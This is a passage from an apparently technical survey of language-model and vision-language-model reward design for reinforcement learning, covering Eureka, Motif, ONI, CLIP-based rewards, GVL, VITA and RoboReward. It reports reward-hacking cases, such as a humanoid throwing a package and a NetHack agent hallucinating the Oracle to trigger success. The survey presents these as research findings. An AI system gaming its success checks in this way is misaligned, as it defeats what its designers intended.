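First attempts on DoorKey averaged 58.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible spread for that average, so most runs must have ended near 0% or near 100%. Either the model sometimes writes a bad program, or training sometimes goes badly on a good one, and these two problems have different remedies.

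To separate the effects of the program and the seed, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of five programs with the same five random seeds, for 25 runs in all. If results vary across programs but hardly change with the seed, the program is responsible for the variation. On DoorKey, the program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%, and the seed for practically none. In a related test, the standard deviation was 0.3 points across ten agents trained on one program, and 47.5 points across agents trained on ten programs with one seed.

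So someone whose agent fails on this task should ask for a new program before trying another training run. If 58.3% of programs work and the rest fail completely, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 93%. Choosing the best of three after short trials gave 92.3%. On KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, but the result was 60.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that separately written programs often share the same flaw, in which case extra attempts help less than calculated.

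The pattern doesn't hold on every task. On KeyCorridor, the program accounted for about half the variance, with an interval from 0% to 90%. It accounted for an estimated 19% on the arm-reaching task Reacher and 7% on the hopping task. Most of the remaining variance on those two tasks came from the seed and from unexplained differences, which include programs doing well with some seeds and badly with others. On tasks like these, a search that trains one agent per candidate, as Eureka's does, can therefore easily select a poor reward program because of a lucky run.

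### Where the repairs fell short

In FourRooms, the agent has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, with no keys or locked doors. Agents succeeded 27.2% of the time when trained only on the task's reward, compared with 19.9% when trained with the language model's first attempts at reward code, 23.3% with revised code and 17.7% with hand-written shaping. Wang and colleagues think the bonuses interfered with exploration, which seems plausible for a task without obvious intermediate steps to reward. First attempts also lowered success to 85.3% on the easy 5×5 DoorKey grid, which agents solve almost perfectly without help.

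Other tasks were too hard to learn with any of the rewards. Success stayed below 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup, where an object blocks the locked door, and on a chain of six rooms.

Adding a general exploration bonus to model-written reward code can also reduce success. On DoorKey, adding a curiosity bonus to the first attempts at reward code cut success from 58.3% to 0.1%. The bonus may have outweighed the task's reward, much as a reward for every step does.

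The automatic warnings may also have led the model to change good code. In a test with three runs per condition, removing the reward-hacking detector raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which the researchers attributed to fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence, because removing a different detector in the same test lowered success from 71% to 18%. That detector couldn't have affected the result, since it only works in trials longer than 1,000 episodes and these had 500. Averages over three runs on this task can evidently differ by 50 points by chance.

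The false alarms are much clearer in the running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no success test, so the software recorded a success rate of 0 even when the average reward was around 2,000. The detector issued a warning after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the running task, HalfCheetah, average return fell from 2,190 for first attempts to 2,040 after revision.

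Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stopped changing. This ended the false warnings, but the result of 2,215 was no better than first attempts, given how much the runs varied. On the hopping task, training for longer worked best. Agents using the simulator's own reward reached a return of 882 with the same total number of episodes as the original revision procedure, which reached 525.

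These results may reflect this particular procedure more than revision in general. Zhang, Xu and Sun (2025) report in *MIRA* faster learning and better final performance than strong baselines on tasks in MuJoCo, the same simulator. While the agent trains, a separate network learns to produce rewards that match the true outcomes, and the language model edits the reward's structure only when training statistics look abnormal.

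### Completing the task in the wrong way

A reward can also pass every success test and still teach behaviour that nobody wanted. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that should walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The success test checks only where the package ends up. With a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Eureka's summaries of training contain only numbers, which can look much the same for a throw and a push.

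Reward Design Agent adds a visual check to this kind of search. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, each with a component for every subtask. The system trains an agent on each program, then gives GPT-5 images of the agent's behaviour and the values of the reward components. GPT-5 scores each subtask as failed, partly done or done, and describes any unintended behaviour. The system keeps the program with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the descriptions to revise the subtasks and the code. This repeats for five rounds.

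In one round on the package task, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 detected that the hands weren't in firm contact and changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.4 but the smaller score is 0, so pushing with one hand no longer earns any reward for forward motion.

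Lee and colleagues compared this system with Eureka, giving both the same model and the same amount of training. They measured the success rate and used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate videos of the trained agents on how well they followed the instruction. The table shows these ratings on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Task | Success: Reward Design Agent | Success: Eureka | Rating: Reward Design Agent | Rating: Eureka |
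|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks, average | 90% | 87% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, average | 42% | 52% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| – Push an object | 67% | 80% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| – Deliver the package | 100% | 95% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| – Go through a door | 0% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| – Basketball layup | 0% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Reward Design Agent and Eureka succeeded about equally often on the tabletop tasks. Eureka did somewhat better on the humanoid tasks, but with three training seeds per task, the difference could be chance. Reward Design Agent received higher ratings in both groups. The package task shows the contrast between success rates and ratings, as does a tabletop task of standing a peg upright, where both systems succeeded every time but Eureka's agents received a rating of only 0.46.

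In a separate test on the package task and a task of plugging in a charger, Eureka's search was changed to analyse the recorded behaviour and to start each round from the previous best agent. These changes raised the average rating from 0.31 to 0.82 and success from 50% to 83%. Most of the improvement came from the analysis, and only a small part from starting with the previous agent. The searches take a lot of computation, with a humanoid task needing 240 to 360 GPU hours.

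The basketball task shows a serious weakness in the ratings. GPT-4.1 gave Reward Design Agent's agents a perfect score on it, although they never completed the task. GPT-4.1's instructions reserved the top mark for videos in which the agent performs every action and achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues observed that the reward for catching the ball had discouraged the agent from learning to throw it, so the rating was almost certainly wrong. This task accounts for more than half of the gap between the two systems' average ratings on the humanoid tasks. Without it, the averages are 0.60 and 0.46.

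The comparison may also favour Reward Design Agent because it selects rewards using one OpenAI model's assessment of the behaviour, and another OpenAI model gives the ratings. If the two models overlook the same faults, the search can raise the rating without improving the behaviour. Eureka selects rewards by success rate, so it doesn't get this benefit. Ratings from people who watched the same videos would show how much this matters. Until then, a model's rating is a useful addition to the success rate, which missed the thrown package, but can't replace it, because the rating missed the failed layups.

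## Can a language model judge an agent's behaviour from text?

Some behaviours, such as stubbornness in a negotiator, are easy for most people to recognise but hard to measure with a reward function. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) therefore used a language model's judgement of the agent's behaviour as the reward.

### Yes or no as a reward

Before training, the user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples of it. After an episode, the system builds a prompt from a description of the task, the user's text, a written account of what the agent did, and a question about whether the agent's behaviour met the user's objective. The model, a version of GPT-3, answers yes or no, and a small program turns the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

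Kwon and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. For example, one simulated user rejects any offer below 30%, and another any offer below 60%. In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose between two actions, and the objective is a well-known one, such as the greatest total payoff. In the negotiation task, which can last 100 steps, two agents divide up books, hats and balls, and the user wants a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive. The researchers also defined each objective exactly so that they could check the results.

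| Setting | Correct labels: baseline | Correct labels: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: baseline | Agent accuracy: GPT-3 reward | Agent accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 without the objective. In the other two settings, it is a small network trained on the same examples GPT-3 received. In the Ultimatum Game, the network did about as well as GPT-3 when both had ten examples, but GPT-3 did better when there was only one example with a short explanation, which the network couldn't use. In the negotiation task, the network needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

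Label accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well an agent will learn. For the "versatile" style, which means never repeating a proposal, the small network answered no 96% of the time. It was right about as often as GPT-3 because around 70% of the negotiations weren't versatile. But an agent that almost always receives a reward of 0 has little to learn from, and the agent trained on these labels did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's labels.

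In a pilot study, ten people chose a style and explained three example negotiations. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching that style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the reversed answers. The agents had therefore learned some of what people meant, although telling a style from its opposite is a fairly easy test.

The method has two main limits. Querying a large model is expensive, and Kwon and colleagues could not afford to do it throughout training in the two simpler settings. They collected GPT-3's answers in advance and reused them, which is possible only when a game has few outcomes. The model also depends on a written account of the episode, and the researchers wrote a separate program for each task to produce it. If an account of the key-and-door grid left out whether the agent opened the door, even a perfect judge couldn't give the right reward.

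### Motif: learning a reward from comparisons

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, avoided both limits in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, NetHack displays a short message such as "You kill the newt!", so nobody has to write the descriptions. *Motif* also makes all its queries to the language model before the agent starts training.

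Motif first needs recorded games, which the researchers obtained from agents trained on the game's score. They drew 500,000 pairs of messages from these recordings and gave them to Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each pair, the model had to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages, and pick the one more likely to indicate progress, or pick neither.

Next, a small network learns to give each message m a score r(m) that agrees with these choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another:

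P(m₁ beats m₂) = exp(r(m₁)) / [ exp(r(m₁)) + exp(r(m₂)) ]

In one pair, Llama 2 chose "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." over "It's solid stone." Suppose the untrained network gives both messages a score of 0. The formula then gives Llama 2's choice a probability of 0.5, and the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is 0.69. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. When they reach 0.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If Llama 2 picks neither message, training moves the two scores closer together.

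Llama 2's explanation for this choice was partly wrong because it treated the staircase as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon, but the message describes a staircase leading up. A few such mistakes do limited damage, because each score depends on many comparisons. Mistakes in comparing nearly equal items also matter less than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent still learned from a model that got up to 46% of its image comparisons wrong, because most of the errors involved similar images.

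The formula determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it would give an agent a large reward just for staying alive and seeing more messages. Motif therefore rescales the scores around their average and sets the lower half to 0. It also divides each reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the second appearance earns 1/8 of the first reward, the third 1/27, and so on. Even endless repetition adds only about a fifth to the first reward. This prevents the kind of reward flooding that Wang and colleagues found in model-written code. Without the division, agents got stuck in loops, pursuing items that their available actions didn't let them use.

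### Results with and without the game's reward

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. However, Motif's reward was not fully independent of the score. The prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold, and the recorded games came from agents that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the instruction about score from the prompt, Motif still performed well, though not as well as before.

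The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon and met monsters it wasn't ready for, while the agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters and survived longer. The Motif agent killed its pet in 33% of games, with large differences between runs. The score-trained agent, which gains points for killing its pet, did so in 99% of games.

Two tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never succeeded, and adding a standard curiosity bonus didn't help. Motif made substantial progress even without the task's reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the curiosity bonus led to a higher final success rate than Motif. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version that gave every message the same reward. It wasn't competitive with Motif, so Llama 2's judgements contributed to the result.

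### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest task gave a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations, but agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task's reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

However, these agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster with a hallucinogenic corpse. They killed and ate it, which made other monsters appear to them in false forms. They then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle. The software checked only which character appeared next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

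Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can produce unintended behaviour together. Agents trained on the task's reward alone did not find the trick, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms hadn't either. It also reports that the researchers suspect Motif's reward led agents to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game.

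The task's success check was faulty from the start, but agents trained on the task's reward alone never succeeded in any way, so they had no real opportunity to exploit the fault. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive long enough to discover it. When the researchers changed the check to reject hallucinating agents, Motif still solved the task, but less often.

### Labelling messages during training

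Motif can't start without recorded games. Collecting them took a billion extra steps and agents trained on a frequent reward, the game's score. A designer who already has such a reward has less need for a language model. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) presents ONI, a system that doesn't need games recorded in advance. ONI sends messages from the agent's own games to a language model during training, and updates the reward as the answers arrive.

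The agent never waits for the language model's labels, so training with ONI still runs at 26,000 to 30,000 steps per second, compared with 32,000 without it. Over a run of two billion steps, which took about 20 hours, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages on one graphics processor, or 0.04% of what the agent observed. Labelling every observation at that rate would have taken more than five years.

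Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the answers into a reward:

| Variant | What the language model does | How a message gets its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Labels a message as helpful or not | The system looks up the label, 1 or 0, and gives 0 if there isn't one yet |
| Classification | Labels a message as helpful or not | A small network predicts the label, including for new messages |
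| Ranking | Picks the better of two messages | A small network gives a Bradley-Terry score, as in Motif |

On the tasks with sparse rewards, classification, retrieval and ranking all did far better than training on the task's reward alone. Classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where the original success check was still in place. Ranking did not clearly improve on classification. Retrieval did almost as well, because the agents saw only the early part of NetHack, where the same messages recur and a simple table of labels covers most of those that matter. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one in a hundred labels, retrieval did much worse, but classification still did well.

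Ranking also depended on which messages the model compared. When the researchers removed duplicates before forming pairs, the agent failed to learn. They suspect that very common messages, including the blank one, then appeared in too few comparisons for the network to score them reliably. An error in the blank message's reward affects a large share of the agent's steps.

The main tasks may not require much judgement from a language model, because a simpler baseline came close to Motif and ONI on them. The baseline uses precomputed word vectors to measure how similar the words of a message are to the words of the goal, and gives a higher reward the more similar they are. It failed when the goal required more understanding. Given one goal of collecting gold without killing monsters and another of killing monsters without collecting gold, it produced two agents that behaved almost identically,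 while ONI produced one agent that focused on gold and another that focused on fighting.

### How much do the prompt and the model matter?

Kwon and colleagues measured how prompt changes affected GPT-3's labels for the "stubborn" negotiating style. With the original prompt, 97% of the labels were correct. Accuracy averaged 91% when "stubborn" was replaced with synonyms and was 93% with other example negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations had the largest effect, lowering accuracy to 79%, which was still better than the trained network's 58%.

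A small change in the labels can have a much larger effect on the trained agent. The Motif researchers wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. Among other changes, it used "message" instead of "description" and asked the model to comment on uncertainty. The game score hardly changed, but on the Oracle task, agents trained with the new prompt went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle instead of learning to hallucinate. Comparing game scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

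Changing the prompt can steer an agent. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, asking the language model to prefer gold led to 106% more gold, asking it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and asking it to prefer going down the dungeon led to 17% more descents. The combat prompt also raised the reward for attacking the agent's pet, which was among the lowest-rewarded events under the default prompt. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that learn reusable skills, presents Motif's procedure as a way to give each skill its own reward.

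The evidence on model size is mixed. Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, gave labels 15% less accurate and led to agents 49% less accurate. Motif reached the third level more often with each larger version of Llama 2, from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. But when Zheng and colleagues ran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, the 8-billion and 70-billion versions did about equally well on the score and Oracle tasks. A small model now seems to be enough for judging short messages from the early game.

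### Comparisons, direct scores and later systems

A model could also score each observation directly. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested this against Motif-style comparisons, reward code, and a measure of similarity between the observation and the goal. They used web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm, where the model judged images. Comparisons were the only method that worked in all four. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind on NetHack. How well reward code worked depended on whether the environment provided suitable variables.

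The same researchers fitted a reward to a language model's comparisons in a grid with a key, a door and a goal. This reward was high when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, and the agent learned in a fraction of the time it needed with only a reward at the goal. In three other environments, the learned rewards correlated with the value functions of well-trained agents, and in Wordle the correlation was almost perfect. A good shaping potential needs this similarity to the value function, but a value-like score used directly as a reward can encourage an agent to stay in a promising state, as happened with the progress function of Zhang and colleagues.

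Motif avoids this by counting repeated messages, but exact counts are hard to keep in many environments. In the 2024 study, Klissarov and colleagues instead instructed the model to prefer sequences without repetition. This matched the original method on NetHack, but only when the model compared whole sequences during training. Performance collapsed when the comparisons were collected beforehand, probably because the agent's behaviour kept changing. Labelling during training, as ONI does, may therefore be necessary for some rewards as well as more convenient.

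Later systems give the model more context than a single message. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reviews each finished episode of a text adventure and rates every action by its full consequences, with negative scores for loops and wasted time. The system stores the results for use in later games instead of training a network on them. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) tests a model that scores a written history from 0 to 1, with or without a running summary of the situation. The paper's alternative method turns each observation into a list of objects and their attributes, and bases the reward on how similar this list is to a goal description in the same form.

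A written record may still leave out evidence that a judge needs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes two remedies for agents that operate computer programs. ProRe's judge checks the live program, and SmartSnap trains the agent to collect screenshots that prove it finished the task. Another system, WebRL, trains its reward model on the current agent's behaviour, so that the agent can't easily drift into situations missing from the reward model's training data. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time as an open problem.

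Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, try to make the judge's errors harmless by using its scores as a potential. A language model splits the task into subgoals and scores each state from 0 to 1 for progress on the current subgoal. The agent receives γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) in addition to the task's reward, where Φ(s, g) is the score for state s and subgoal g. They argue that the guarantee of Ng and colleagues then applies, so the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are. In a test on a three-state task, it stayed the same even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the reward.

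But the guarantee fails when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up the key and its score for "get the key" rises from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, it receives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The next step starts from the score for "open the door", which may be 0, so nothing cancels the 0.9. The agent has in effect received an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal, which can make an unnecessary detour worthwhile. This could matter in practice, because in a test on 20 MiniGrid tasks, the model's plans averaged 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the human-written plans. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

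Hounwanou and colleagues don't claim their system learns faster than existing ones. In a small trial on a 6×6 DoorKey grid, the software that checks whether subgoals are complete didn't recognise the wording of the language model's plans.

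## Can a vision-language model reward an agent from images and video?

A language model can judge the messages that NetHack prints, but a robot folding a cloth produces no messages, and the position of every part of the cloth is hard to describe in a sentence. A camera captures most of this information without a task-specific program, so researchers have also tried to get rewards from models that take images as input.

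### Measuring how well an image fits a sentence

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model from 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a sentence. Training on captioned images pulled the embeddings of each image and its caption together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart, so the embedding of a photo of someone kneeling ends up close to that of the words "a person kneeling".

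Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this closeness directly as the reward. If s is the embedding of the current image and g that of the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = s · g

It is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

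Much of an image, such as the background, has nothing to do with the task but still affects its embedding. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore proposed a correction that uses a second, neutral sentence. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the neutral sentence is "a humanoid robot", with embedding b. The direction from b to g then represents the change the task requires. The correction moves s towards proj(s), the nearest point on the line through b and g, before comparing it with g:

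R = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g ‖²

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how far s moves. At 0, the formula reduces to s · g, and at 1, only the position along the line counts.

Suppose embeddings had three coordinates, with g = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and the third coordinate reflecting the background. Image A, at (0.6, 0, 0.8), shows a kneeling robot against an unusual background. Image B, at (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), shows a robot halfway down against a plain one. Simple similarity to g is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which wrongly ranks B higher. The projections of A and B lie 80% and 50% of the way from b to g, so with α = 1 the rewards are 0.96 and 0.75. But projecting onto the line may also discard relevant information, and in the experiments most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

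CLIP's rewards worked much better when the images looked realistic. In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, agents couldn't learn from these rewards with the standard, abstract graphics. With a textured car and mountain, they succeeded every time at most values of α. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel in 36% of test episodes with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with both those textures and a better camera angle. The coloured squares of the key-and-door grid would probably cause CLIP similar trouble.

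With the improved graphics and simple similarity, without the correction, the humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of episodes, and never at "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it, and one person labelled the episodes, so the success rates are approximate.

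Only the largest of four CLIP models gave a reward that could train an agent to kneel. The other three led to 0% success, even though the rewards matched human labels steadily better as model size increased. The reward's accuracy alone would therefore not have shown how large a model was needed for training to work. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also reports that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents in two other visual environments.

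Body poses are a favourable case because one image shows the whole pose and the differences between poses are large. Success in handling objects often depends on a centimetre or two. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the similarity reward over an expert's run at a manipulation task, finds that it only partly follows the expert's progress, and concludes that it is often too coarse for such tasks.

### Choosing the better of two images

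*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes Motif's idea of learning from comparisons and applies it to images. The agent and a small reward network start out random. The system stores images while the agent practises. At intervals, it draws random pairs and asks a large vision-language model which image in each pair better achieves a goal stated in one sentence.

Each comparison takes two prompts. The model answers the first by describing both images and comparing them in its own words. The second prompt contains that description and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward network on the others with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then recalculates the reward for every stored step, because the agent keeps learning from those steps and their old rewards are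 out of date. Leaving out the description lowered performance on three of the four tasks where the researchers tried it.

RL-VLM-F was tested on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling any. On all seven, it did better than every alternative that used only images and a goal sentence. CLIP similarity solved only the pole task.

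The researchers also trained agents on error-free comparisons, computed from the simulator's human-written reward. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these agents on every task except folding the cloth. It did better at sweeping the cube, perhaps because the human-written reward also increases when the robot grasps the cube, which the task doesn't require.

In one alternative, the same model scored each image from 0 to 1. This did worse on all seven tasks, possibly because most images early in training get the same score. In the drawer task, nearly every early image shows a closed drawer, so most of the scores were probably 0, and the reward network learned to output 0 everywhere. Comparing two images can still be informative when both show failures, since one may be slightly closer to success.

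The labels were right more often than wrong on every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. The learned rewards were still noisy, and on the cube task the reward didn't peak where an expert's run had made the most progress.

The experiments also relied on help that would be harder to get with a real robot. In the drawer, ball and cube tasks, the simulator made the robot invisible so that the model would focus on the object. The agent received exact positions from the simulator, and only the reward came from images. Wang and colleagues used Gemini Pro for most tasks, but it did so badly on the cloth task that they switched to GPT-4V.

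A single image also doesn't show movement, so a model can't tell from it whether a drawer is opening or closing. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) keeps the two-stage questioning but compares short sequences, showing the model the first, middle and last image of each.

### Estimating progress through a video

A model given a whole video can estimate how much of the task is complete in each frame, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a video of an expert, researchers usually take the true progress at frame t of T to be t/T. These estimates resemble a value function, which also rises as the agent nears its goal.

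A vision-language model can estimate an agent's progress from video by giving a task-completion percentage for each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* that when the frames are shown in order, the model tends to give steadily rising percentages for any video, including videos of failures, because the order suggests the expected answer. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames to remove this cue.

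GVL takes 30 frames from a video and labels the first one, because frames of a drawer opening could otherwise equally show it closing. The model receives the other frames in random order, along with the task, and estimates the percentage of the task completed by each. All the frames are in one prompt and the model makes each estimate with its earlier ones in view, which helps keep the numbers consistent. GVL needs no training, although the prompt can include a worked example from another video.

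Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation to test GVL on many kinds of robot. It compares the order of the predicted values with the true order of the frames, and runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. If GVL predicts values of 0%, 40%, 30% and 90% for four frames in their true order, the middle two values are out of order and the correlation is 0.8.

GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.74 on RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations. On a subset of the same data, the average was −0.08 when the model saw each frame separately, so most of the useful information came from seeing the frames together. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median was only 0.12. The median rose to 0.37 when the model was given one worked example of the same task, and videos of people doing the task also helped.

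A failed attempt often contains repeated or aimless movements that are hard to put in order, so a low correlation can also indicate failure. In six simulated tasks, GVL classified episodes as successes or failures with 71% accuracy, or 75% with a worked example. Asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded gave 62% accuracy. Of the episodes classified as successes, only 33% were correct when the model was asked directly, compared with 71% for GVL.

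The researchers then used GVL to train real two-armed robots to imitate human demonstrations. They weighted each recorded action by exp(τ(v′ − v)), where v and v′ are the estimated progress before and after the action and τ sets how strongly the change in progress affects the weight. With τ at 5, an action that raised progress from 0.4 to 0.5 would count about 1.6 times as much as one that changed nothing.

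Compared with plain imitation, this improved success on four of seven tasks, made no difference on one and lowered it on two. The average rose only from 54% to 57%. The two tasks where success fell, opening a drawer and removing gears, also had the lowest correlations, at 0.09 and 0.19. The overhead camera didn't show enough detail in these tasks to judge progress. With ten trials per task, these results are rough, but it seems worth checking the correlation on a few demonstrations before using the estimates.

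Shuffling has a cost, because the order of events can carry real information. A half-folded shirt may look the same whether someone is folding it or unfolding it. Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, kept the frames in order and gave the estimator a memory. VITA passes each frame and the task description through CLIP and joins the two embeddings into one list of numbers, z. A small network f, with adjustable weights θ, then changes slightly after every frame, even when VITA is only making predictions:

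θ_new = θ − η ∇ ‖ f(P z; θ) − Q z ‖²

P and Q are fixed tables of weights that produce two different views of z, and f tries to predict one view from the other. ∇ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step taken in the opposite direction. The update needs no label for the new video. Because each update starts from the last one, f's weights come to reflect what has happened so far. A final part of the network then estimates progress from f's output. During training on about 3,000 expert videos from one type of robot, VITA learned starting weights and views for which these updates improve the estimates.

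Over ten sets of expert videos, some with new tasks, surroundings or robots, VITA's correlation averaged 0.69, compared with 0.28 for GVL and 0.03 for simple CLIP similarity. VITA's lead isn't decisive, because a program that ignored the images and counted frames would score 1. VITA sees the frames in order and was trained to predict t/T, the fraction of the video elapsed, so it could have partly learned to count frames. An ordinary network with a memory, trained on the same videos, also averaged 0.69.

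Ziakas and Russo checked for this by comparing expert videos with videos from a partly random controller, which a good estimator should order less accurately. VITA and GVL gave the expert videos the higher correlation in all five comparisons, and the ordinary memory network did so in four. This supports VITA, but the evidence is limited to five comparisons.

VITA's estimates also served as rewards on ten simulated robot tasks, where the agents learned only from recorded expert runs. Agents trained with VITA's rewards scored 0.815, compared with 0.779 for the simulator's own reward, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. CLIP-based rewards did nearly as well, at 0.746 to 0.785, even though CLIP similarity hardly tracked progress in the real videos. The expert recordings probably made the tasks fairly easy whatever the reward. Because the agents never acted during training, they also couldn't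 seek out situations where the estimates were wrong.

### Making failures to learn from

General-purpose models have seen few videos of robots nearly succeeding. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models specifically to score robot episodes and built a benchmark to compare them with others. Each model watches a complete episode and gives it a single score:

| Score | State at the end of the episode |
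|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

They chose this scale after a simulation experiment. They trained a vision-language model to predict the simulator's reward in three forms, then used its predictions to train robots. The robots learned nearly as well as with the true reward when the model predicted either a continuous progress score or a five-level one, but did significantly worse when it only judged whether they had succeeded. People also find it easier to rate progress consistently on five levels than to give an exact number.

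The main obstacle was a lack of failed episodes to train on. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot episodes from many laboratories, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these could learn to give every episode a 5. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from the successful videos in two ways.

The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on the shelf, which the robot has only partly done, or to clean the pot, which it hasn't done at all. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans how instructions for scores 1 to 4 should differ. A smaller language model then writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks them and rejects inconsistent sets.

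The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. A video that stops just after the gripper touches the pepper shows very little progress, and one that stops with the pepper above the pot shows more. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too. ReWiND, an earlier system, rewinds successful videos to get examples of lost progress.

The researchers added episodes from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' progress on tasks. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of 45,072 examples.

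Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the model's error. The benchmark measures error as the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so predicting 4, 3 and 3 when the answers are 5, 3 and 1 gives an error of 1. The 4-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.845 after training on all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without any artificial failures. On the RoboArena episodes alone, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. Real failures from one type of robot were evidently enough to train the model for that robot, but not to recognise failures elsewhere.

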